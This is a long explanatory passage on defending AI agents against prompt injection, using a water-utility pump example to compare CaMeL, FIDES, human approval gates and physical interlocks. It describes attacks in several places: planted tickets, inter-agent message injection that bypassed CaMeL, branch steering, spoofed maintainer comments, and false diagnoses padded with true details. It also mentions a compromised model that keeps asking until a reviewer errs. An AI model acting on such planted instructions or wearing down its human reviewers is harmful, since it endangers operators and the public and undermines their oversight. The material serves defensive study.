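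Because CaMeL writes the whole program first, other software can inspect it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses a tool called a model checker to test rules against all those paths. One example rule forbids isolating a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The utility could similarly require a level reading before any setpoint change. The method treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

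### Results with and without CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent directs several others. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and it counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's goal. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

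CaMeL helped the older models most. It cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. One task asks which of a chiller's sensors are relevant to an overheating compressor. On 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no policies at the fifth step, so the figures measure only the effect of the fixed program.

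On this benchmark, CaMeL seems a poor choice for the strongest models, because they lost more than 13 points and the attacks it removed hardly ever worked. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect those particular attacks. An attacker who rewords a planted command a thousand times may eventually find a version that GPT-5.5 obeys. With CaMeL, no wording can add a step to a program that already exists. CaMeL is therefore most useful to a company that expects persistent attackers and could not tolerate even one success.

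Every attack that got past CaMeL used messages between agents. The first agent correctly kept the untrusted text in a variable, but inserted it into a message to a second agent, whose privileged model treated the message as a request from its user. Sentry's agent passed planted text to Cursor in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each message into an instruction, which can't depend on any tool result, and variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. No attack succeeded against this version, multi-CaMeL, but it lowered the score on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

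Labels can also disappear when an agent condenses its notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how the agent could use it. A note that Station 4's pump is drawing in air might lose the detail that the claim came from a public ticket. Summarising all the notes together causes the opposite error, because one public ticket makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately. *SPA* (2026) presents a planner that carries labels from one user request to the next.

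### The pump station with a fixed program

Suppose the operator asks a CaMeL-style agent to deal with the morning's tickets for Station 4. The privileged model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
for ticket in get_tickets(station=4):
    fault = ask_reader("Which fault does this report?", ticket,
                       answers=["air in pump", "other"])
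    if fault == "air in pump":
        level = ask_reader("Which level does it ask for?", ticket,
                           answer_type=number)
        change_setpoint(station=4, level=level)
    else:
        forward_to_operator(ticket)
```

One ticket contains a planted order to raise the setpoint at Station 7. Even if the order fools the quarantined model, that model can answer the first question only with "air in pump" or "other" and the second only with a number. The only line that changes a setpoint specifies Station 4, so the agent never produces a call for Station 7.

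In another ticket, someone falsely reports a gurgling pump and requests a level of 1.8 metres. The quarantined model correctly extracts 1.8. The interpreter labels this value as coming from a public ticket, so a policy that accepts levels only from the utility's staff denies the call.

Suppose the program contains the new level, as `change_setpoint(station=4, level=1.8)`. The value then has a trusted source, but the false report still determines whether that line runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an abstract case of this, in which a program sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The attacker determines which number the program sends, but neither number is labelled untrusted.

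CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also labelling whatever depends on an untrusted condition. Combined with a policy that requires a trusted source, it would deny the setpoint change whether the report was true or false, and the operator would have to deal with both cases.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack it calls "branch steering" on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent's program may include a step for closing cookie notices, and an attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as one. The agent then clicks on the advertisement while still following its program.

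Labels don't help against someone who lifts the float of Station 4's level sensor. If the utility treats its own sensors as trusted, even strict mode will allow a setpoint change based on the false reading.

The utility does gain a limit on what an attacker can do. If a program contains $k$ yes-or-no conditions, no loops and only fixed values, an attacker who controls every answer can choose between at most

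$$2^k$$

courses of action. With three conditions there are eight, and an engineer can check whether the utility could tolerate each of them. An ordinary agent offers no such list.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe CaMeL and Willison's design as two examples of a broader approach. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents would still be useful. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

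They give six patterns. The last column applies each to the pump station.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted ticket can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent can't use tickets |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the values in those calls |
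| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers | Get itself sorted into the wrong group, without affecting how the system reads other tickets |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through variables | Change what the variables contain |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change values or decide a branch |
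| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Whatever it could do before, because this pattern guards against malicious users |

The map-reduce pattern shows how much isolation can limit the effect of a planted instruction. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a separate model processes each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An instruction planted in a file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting a false invoice. If the utility used this pattern, its main remaining problem would be the invented report of a gurgling pump.

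### Tracking information without fixing the plan

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose its steps as it goes, and tracks how far untrusted information has spread. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything that the agent derives from $x$ and $y$ gets the label

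$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

where $\sqcup$ combines the restrictions of both. A summary of an operator's note and a public ticket is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The agent's context has a label too. FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables. The model can read a variable if it needs to, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on. This works like Brauchler's rule for dropping privileges, except that the agent can keep its privileges until it needs to read something untrusted.

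FIDES also allows a compromise in which the model sees only a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. A policy can allow an action based on that answer because one bit cannot hold a planted instruction. But at the pump station, controlling that answer can be enough for an attacker if the question is whether the pump is drawing in air.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, and FIDES with its policies allowed none. With the policies switched off, FIDES allowed 21, because the agent could read untrusted text and then continue as before. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column is the share of tasks that they call data-dependent, meaning that the right steps or answer depend on what the agent reads during the task.

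| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES lost about 46 points in both banking and messaging, where data-dependent tasks were most common. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. In travel, the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble working with variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

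In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of these defences. Many companies wouldn't let an unprotected agent act freely, and would make it ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%, because it tells the model what the policies are so the model can take them into account when planning. The objection is fair only for a company that would otherwise require all those approvals.

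*APPA* (2026) reports utility between 64.2% and 91% for another system of this kind, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected trials. If those trials were representative, the true attack success rate would be at most about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

### Why diagnosis resists a fixed plan

When a payment service slows down, an engineer might look at the error rate, then at the failing component's log, then at whatever that log suggests. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes good incident response as repeated hypothesis testing by people who can see only part of the system. Each result determines the next question, so the investigation is data-dependent.

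A fixed program has to contain a response to everything it might find. If an investigation takes six checks and each can have five results, a complete plan covers $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences. Loops and shared steps would make the program much shorter, but the privileged model would still have to anticipate every kind of result. This is hard in an outage because outages often have causes that nobody anticipated.

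The privileged model could avoid this by writing a new program after each result, but it would then have to read the result, including any text an attacker had planted in it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents failed most of their failed tasks because they had committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent could add a tool call when a result showed that it needed one. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program that had called it continued anyway. This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker, and at a pump station it could lead to a setpoint change based on the wrong day's readings.

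AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20 data-dependent tasks, but on either count, an agent can plan most of the tasks in advance. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require the agent to replan and to follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's request to log in. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan suffered "severe utility drops". Li and colleagues judge almost all ten defences they tested to be either too insecure or too restrictive for real use.

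The main comparison of defences used GPT-4o. Newer models may cope better, since CaMeL reduced the performance of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 less than that of weaker models on AssetOpsBench. But even an excellent planner can't anticipate a fact it could learn only from the log.

Better designs also help. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system for computer-operating agents. COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for an earlier CaMeL-based agent, though both failed more than half.

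No published study appears to measure how much CaMeL impairs an agent that is diagnosing a live outage. The closest figure is the loss of 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench. The loss during an outage could well be larger, because an outage is likely to involve more surprises than a benchmark task about known equipment.

### Free to read, restricted in acting

Operations agents can separate diagnosis from repair. *AOI* (2026) describes a cloud agent in which one component investigates with read-only access and another makes changes through a controlled gate. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) proposes a similar architecture, in which a planner picks the next check and a separate broker can enforce permissions on every tool.

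The investigating part can then read whatever evidence seems relevant, since reading a log doesn't operate a pump. It still needs some limits, because a query to an outside service could disclose private data, a risk Willison recognised in his 2023 rules.

The weak point is the handover. If the investigator passes on its diagnosis as free text, that text can include planted words that influence the part that acts, as happened between the CaMeL agents. The utility could prevent this by making the investigator choose from a short list of repairs, each with fixed values. This would rule out some of the harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, such as adding a malicious software source.

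A false diagnosis could still lead the investigator to choose the wrong action from the list. For example, the invented report of a gurgling pump can lead it to raise Station 4's setpoint to 1.8 metres if that action is listed. But the utility can consider in advance what would happen if each action were taken on a false diagnosis. It could then let a ticket alone trigger the actions that would do little harm, such as an inspection, and require more evidence or the operator's approval for the rest.

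## Human approval of privileged actions

An approval step holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. If the agent at the water utility proposed raising Station 4's setpoint from 1.3 to 1.8 metres, the software around it would wait for the duty operator's answer. Approval stops a confused deputy only if the operator can tell who wants the change. Tymshare's operating system lacked that information when it opened the billing file.

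### What the approver has to see

Suppose the operator sees only a request to let the agent change a setpoint. The operator told the agent to deal with tickets, and tickets sometimes call for setpoint changes, so the operator has no obvious reason to refuse. A better prompt would name the station, give the old and new levels, and show that the only basis for the change is a ticket from the public website. The operator could then ask for a level reading before approving the change.

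An action can look harmless even when the approval prompt shows it exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all what the user expects, so the user can spot the problem only by learning how the agent made the file. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the prompt to quote the user's original restriction, give the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and the steps that led to it, and link each claim to a record the user can open.

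Those records should come from software that logs the tool calls, because the agent's explanation may repeat a mistake the attacker caused. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes planted text that makes a model mistake an outsider's words for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. In one demonstration, a GitHub issue comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer tricked coding agents into running malicious commands. An agent fooled this way could well name the maintainer as the source when justifying its request to an approver.

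The approval must also apply only to the action the person saw. If the agent changes 1.8 metres to 2.4 after the operator clicks, the software should require a new approval. "Always allow" buttons remove this protection. In the mock-pump experiment with the PDF, the engineer had already clicked one and never saw a request. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a compromise where "Always Allow" covers only a defined boundary, such as a particular resource, instead of everything a tool can do. The operator could use such a button to allow level readings at Station 4 without allowing setpoint changes.

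### Approval rates and fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are routine, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their care is how often they refuse dangerous commands.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

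The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than an engineer at a utility would. But a real attacker would usually supply a plausible reason for the command. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

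A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, can look routine whatever code the script contains.

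Of 16 users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working more than growing trust.

Some evidence also suggests that reviewers habituate over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would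 have had good reason to approve more and comment less.

### Reviewers and planted content

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests were malicious, in scenarios where an attacker controls some of the content the agent reads. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
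|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the data are compatible with no benefit. Stating the effect didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each of the last two displays.

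These reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because half the requests they saw were malicious. An operator who sees one attack a month has less reason to be suspicious. Even under these favourable conditions, reviewers using the best display approved about a quarter of the malicious requests.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had manipulated, mostly through planted content. Participants who saw a warning notice at the start noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases and correctly identified the attack in 2.7%. When an alert interrupted participants at suspicious agent output, the figures were 25% and 17.2%. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

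The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task that required comparing details. But a real system would first have to recognise the suspicious output, and detectors often miss planted text.

### True details in a false diagnosis

An agent can make a false diagnosis more convincing by adding real details to it. In Pasquini and colleagues' demonstration, the attacker used planted text to blame a burst of errors on the web server's lack of support for current encryption and to recommend an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent itself looked up the server's exact software version, openresty/1.15.8.1rc1, and reported it as the outdated version responsible for the errors.

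An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct. This would confirm which software the server was running, but not that the software had caused the errors, which came from the attacker's faulty requests. The correct version number could still lead the engineer to trust the false explanation.

Pasquini and colleagues observed that agents often add details like this, and argue that the details help the attacker's remedy pass human review, but they didn't test this with human reviewers. Their success rate measures how often agents chose a harmful repair, whether or not an engineer would have approved it. It is reasonable to infer that the details persuade engineers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

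A good approval prompt could counter it by labeling each part of the diagnosis with its source. The version number would be labeled "read from the server", and the cause and the repair would be labeled "from text entered by a website visitor". The engineer would then have an obvious reason to refuse, even without knowing anything about encryption.

### A day with 200 requests

Suppose agents at a company make 200 requests a day, exactly one of which is malicious, and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of the malicious ones. If the days are independent, the chance that at least one malicious request gets through in $d$ days is

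$$1 - c^d.$$

If a reviewer catches a malicious request with probability $c = 13.6\%$, as in Anthropic's experiment, and one arrives each day, it gets through on 86% of days. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of them has a 52% chance of missing at least one in a week.

At 33 seconds each, the 200 decisions take nearly two hours. A reviewer who also refuses legitimate requests as often as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best display will reject about 28 of the other 199 each day. Nearly all the refusals will then be mistakes, and coworkers will probably press the reviewer to approve more.

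The company could instead ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. Suppose this covers 20 requests a day. In the same two hours, the reviewer could spend six minutes on each, so assume the catch rate rises to 50%. The company could also require approval from two people, who the table assumes judge independently.

| Policy | Decisions a day | Chance of catching the malicious request |
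|---|---|---|
| One person, every action | 200 | 13.6% |
| Two people, every action | 400 | 25.4% |
| One person, irreversible actions | 20 | 50% if it is among the 20, otherwise 0% |
| Two people, irreversible actions | 40 | 75% if it is among the 20, otherwise 0% |

On these assumptions, reviewing only irreversible actions works better than reviewing everything if the malicious request is among the 20 more than about 27% of the time. The 50% is a guess, but the comparison shows why the company's choice of which actions to review matters so much.

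Reversing a command may not reverse its effects. The operator can lower a setpoint again in seconds, but can't take back the sewage that overflowed in the meantime. An engineer can remove a malicious software source, but the attacker's program may already have run. The company therefore has to classify actions by their worst likely result rather than by whether the command can be undone.

Whether an action needs approval can also depend on what the agent has read. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated a fully compromised model behind a strict automatic gate. Requiring human approval for only the most severe actions made no difference, because the gate already blocked the harmful ones. When less severe actions also needed approval after the agent had read untrusted content, successful attacks fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, while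 approval requests rose from 0.31 to 0.57 per ordinary task. But the simulated reviewers started with a 90% catch rate, far above what Anthropic measured, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

Without the gate, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every simulated episode, because it could keep asking until a reviewer made a mistake. A fixed limit on requests per task prevents this. The limit is also useful with honest agents, because agents look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

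None of these experiments tested a second approver. The table's figures for two approvers are probably optimistic, because both would see the same misleading screen and the second might rely on the first. Two people who can each refuse will also block more legitimate work. The second approval is more useful if it comes from someone with separate evidence, such as a technician at the station.

A company can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This works for code, but a sandbox can't contain the effects of a real setpoint change. A company could also ask people to approve whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections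 surely concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review with little transparency or control.

### What a person can add

The case for human approval is strongest when requests are few and the person knows something the agent doesn't. The invented report of a gurgling pump passes per-call authorization, but the operator may know that a crew inspected the pump yesterday and found nothing wrong, or that a storm is coming and the station's spare pump is away for repair. These facts may not be in any system that an automatic rule could check. The operator can also phone someone to check the report.

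Some experimental evidence supports oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used manipulative websites, completing some tasks alone and others while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

Hossain and colleagues suggest giving people the cases that software can't decide. Their automatic monitor labels each action allowed, forbidden or unknown. When used as a gate, it cut the number of harmful actions one agent carried out in 120 attacked runs from 52 to 6, without human input. But when some records were missing, blocking every unknown action meant the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. A person could review those actions instead, as long as the prompt showed what was missing.

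Those who favour automating routine work still want people to review the most serious actions. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor results. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all coding but switches back to manual approval when the work affects other teams. Dario Pasquini, interviewed for The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), recommended sandboxing and having a human confirm any high-stakes operation.

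This advice is compatible with the low catch rates if the reviewer has time and a separate source of evidence. An operator who has only the ticket can't judge the report of gurgling any better than the agent can, but can leave the setpoint alone and send a technician to listen to the pump.

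## Harmful actions that the agent is permitted to take

Suppose the utility also has a drinking-water tank, and the agent may start the pump that fills it. The tank has 200 cubic metres of room and the pump adds 50 an hour, so the tank overflows after four hours if nobody draws water. A false level reading shows 300 cubic metres of room, and the agent runs the pump for six hours. Every permission check passes, because the operator asked for a full tank and has the right to start this pump, and the tool call names the correct pump. Privilege separation doesn't help, because some part of the system has to be able to start the pump, and that part relies on the level reading.

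Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, describe the same gap in equipment maintenance. An agent's tool call can report that a healthy machine has three cycles of use left. The agent is permitted to use the tool, and the number comes from a legitimate source, but it is wrong and acting on it is expensive. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a list of threats to robots run by language models, also has separate entries for software that doesn't check whether a command belongs to the robot's mission and software that doesn't check whether the command's speeds and positions are safe.

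### What narrower permissions leave

Narrower permissions block most attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues tested 33 working variants of their attacks against four automatic gates. A list of allowed tools let 27 through, simple checks on the values in each call let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The strictest gate, which tied each permission to the current task, let one through.

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran two small open models behind the strictest gate. The larger model attempted the attacker's action in 84% of episodes, and the action went through in 7.7%. These successes all came from one task, in which the agent had to report a system's pressure and planted text led it to write a false report. The gate could check where the report went but not whether the pressure was normal, and they conclude that more checks on the values can't stop these remaining attacks.

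The test probably understates the problem for a pump. It counted an action as harmful only if the user's request didn't authorize it, so starting the requested pump at the wrong time would not have counted.

*PRISM* (2026), a method for removing an agent's unnecessary tools, has a similar limit. Its threat model covers attackers who make the agent call tools that its task doesn't need, but the task does need the tank's pump. *Silent Egress* (2026) similarly argues that a sandbox does little to prevent misuse of web requests when fetching web pages is part of the agent's job.

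The utility could narrow the permission further, for example by allowing the agent to start only this pump and only at night. But if the agent can start the pump when the tank is low, it can also start it when a false reading makes a nearly full tank look low. A rule that allowed starts only at low levels wouldn't prevent this, because the software enforcing it would rely on the same false reading. Removing the permission would work, but then the agent couldn't fill the tank.

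### Five checks that don't rely on the agent

The volume of water that spills is

$$S = \max(0,\; qT - V),$$

where $q$ is the pump's rate, $T$ is how long it runs and $V$ is the room in the tank. The false reading leaves $q$ and $V$ as they were. It changes only the agent's choice of $T$, so the utility can prevent the overflow by limiting $T$ in some way that doesn't involve the agent.

The table shows what happens when the agent tries to run the pump for six hours. The float switch sits on the water and cuts the pump's power when 20 cubic metres of room remain.

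| Protection | Pump stops after | Water spilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 100 cubic metres |
| Three-hour limit, then a compulsory rest | 3 hours | None |
| Three-hour limit, but the agent may restart at once | 6 hours in total | 100 cubic metres |
| Three-hour limit and rest, with only 100 cubic metres of room at the start | 3 hours | 50 cubic metres |
| Working float switch | 3 hours 36 minutes | None |
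| Stuck float switch | 6 hours | 100 cubic metres |

**Fixed operating limits**, such as the three-hour limit, stop any deception that needs an extreme value, whether the attacker used a planted command or a false reading. A limit fails if its designer assumed the wrong conditions, as in the fourth row, where only a two-hour limit would be safe because there is only 100 cubic metres of room. It also fails if an attacker can change it. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, or had default passwords or none, so a limit stored in one of them protects very little.

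**Rate limits** restrict how much the agent can do in a given time, such as three hours of pumping in any twelve. They stop an attacker from quickly doing harm by repeating a permitted action, or from changing every station before anyone notices. A patient attacker can still do damage slowly. If customers draw 10 cubic metres an hour, each twelve-hour period adds 150 and removes 120, so the tank gradually fills and overflows during the fourth run, about 39 hours after the first began. Without the limit, it would have overflowed after five hours. The delay gives the utility's staff more than a day to look at the tank.

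A second, independent measurement can expose a false reading, but only if it measures the right thing. If a flow meter on the pipe showed that the pump had added 50 cubic metres in an hour, but the level reading hadn't moved, the software could raise an alarm. The flow meter would not expose a level reading that was always 100 cubic metres too optimistic, because it measures how much water arrives and not how much is already there. A second level gauge would reveal that error, unless both gauges sent their readings through a device that the attacker controlled.

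**A hard-wired interlock** is a physical connection that prevents a dangerous state without using software. In the tank, the float switch breaks the pump's power circuit, so no command from the agent can keep the pump running. This prevents overfilling however the agent is deceived, even if an attacker controls it completely. An interlock can fail if the float sticks or if a maintenance crew bypasses it and forgets to reconnect it.

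Attackers make such failures more dangerous. If the float is out of order 1% of the time, and ordinary faults would overfill the tank once in ten years without it, the tank should overflow about once in a thousand years. But an attacker who can deceive the agent every week only has to keep trying until the float is out of order, so the utility would need to test the float more often than an estimate based on accidents suggests.

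Each interlock also guards against only one danger. The tank's float switch does not help if a false reading makes an empty tank look full and the agent leaves the pump off. The utility would need another float near the bottom to start the pump. At Station 4, where the pump empties a sewage well, the dangerous action is stopping the pump, so a float near the rim should turn it on. This would limit the harm from the invented report of gurgling, though it would not restore the spare room the higher setpoint had used up.

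In **fallback to manual or conventional control**, people or an ordinary controller take over from the agent. This ends an ongoing deception, since planted text has no effect on a simple controller that starts and stops a pump at set levels. However, the switch needs a trigger, which an undetected deception doesn't provide. The conventional controller may also use the same false sensor readings.

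Manual control needs enough people who know how to do it. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, summarises an industry coalition's report that cites the survey.

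Cloud systems can have similar protections. A company might let its agent restart at most 5% of its servers at a time, and might measure the service's speed from outside its own network. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially as the agent gets closer to being able to make changes.

### Testing a reading against physics

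Without a second sensor, software can still check whether a reading is physically plausible. Arunkumar and colleagues built such a check for agents that schedule maintenance. A separate program estimates how many cycles of use a machine has left, and the agent decides whether to order maintenance now, order an inspection or do nothing.

A simple range check would accept any estimate from 0 to 125 cycles, the highest value the program gives. It would miss the most expensive attack, making a failing machine look healthy, because the false estimate is within that range. The level reading of 300 cubic metres would also pass a range check if the tank is sometimes that empty.

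ConfGuard therefore compares each estimate with the machine's own history. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. From up to 30 earlier estimates that it accepted, the monitor calculates the lowest and highest values it should now expect, $A^{\downarrow}$ and $A^{\uparrow}$. Apart from a separate check near zero, it scores a new estimate $f$ as

$$s = \max(A^{\downarrow} - f,\; f - A^{\uparrow},\; 0)$$

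and refers the decision to a person if $s$ is above a threshold.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, with the open model Qwen3-14B as the agent. Small changes to the sensor data made healthy engines look almost worn out. When the agent had only a defensive prompt, the system then issued a harmful maintenance decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Adding a monitor for permissions and data sources left the rate at 54%, because the false estimate broke none of the monitor's rules. ConfGuard reduced the rate to 12% and referred 8% of ordinary decisions to a person.

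When used alone, the half of ConfGuard that compares the agent's decision with the one a fixed rule derives from the same estimate raised harmful decisions to 88%. Under attack, the model had sometimes cautiously ordered an inspection. Because the false estimate called for immediate maintenance, the check rejected the inspection and had the model try again. Even a check that is entirely separate from the model can enforce a deception if it uses the same false data.

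The physics check was also vulnerable to slow attacks. An idealised attacker who kept every step within the accepted range could gradually shift the history used to judge later estimates. This attacker caused false alarms for 63.8% of the readings from healthy engines, compared with 100% under the simple range check. In a version with a shorter history, making the monitor stricter raised the share of ordinary decisions referred to people from 3% to 16.5%, but reduced the attacker's success only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

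An attacker who can't cause a wrong decision may still be able to trigger so many of those referrals that the agent does no useful work. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a second goal for the attacker.

### The official guidance

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2025).

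The agencies' guidance describes plants using the Purdue Model, which arranges systems in levels. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies report that simpler predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. The pump-station agent doesn't fit this arrangement, because it reads tickets from the business side and sends commands to controllers.

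The agencies prefer designs that push data from the plant to the AI system without giving that system persistent access to the plant. An agent in such a design could receive the tank's level and recommend filling it, but would have no standing connection through which to start the pump. A deceived agent therefore could not act directly, though false data from the plant could still lead it to make a wrong recommendation.

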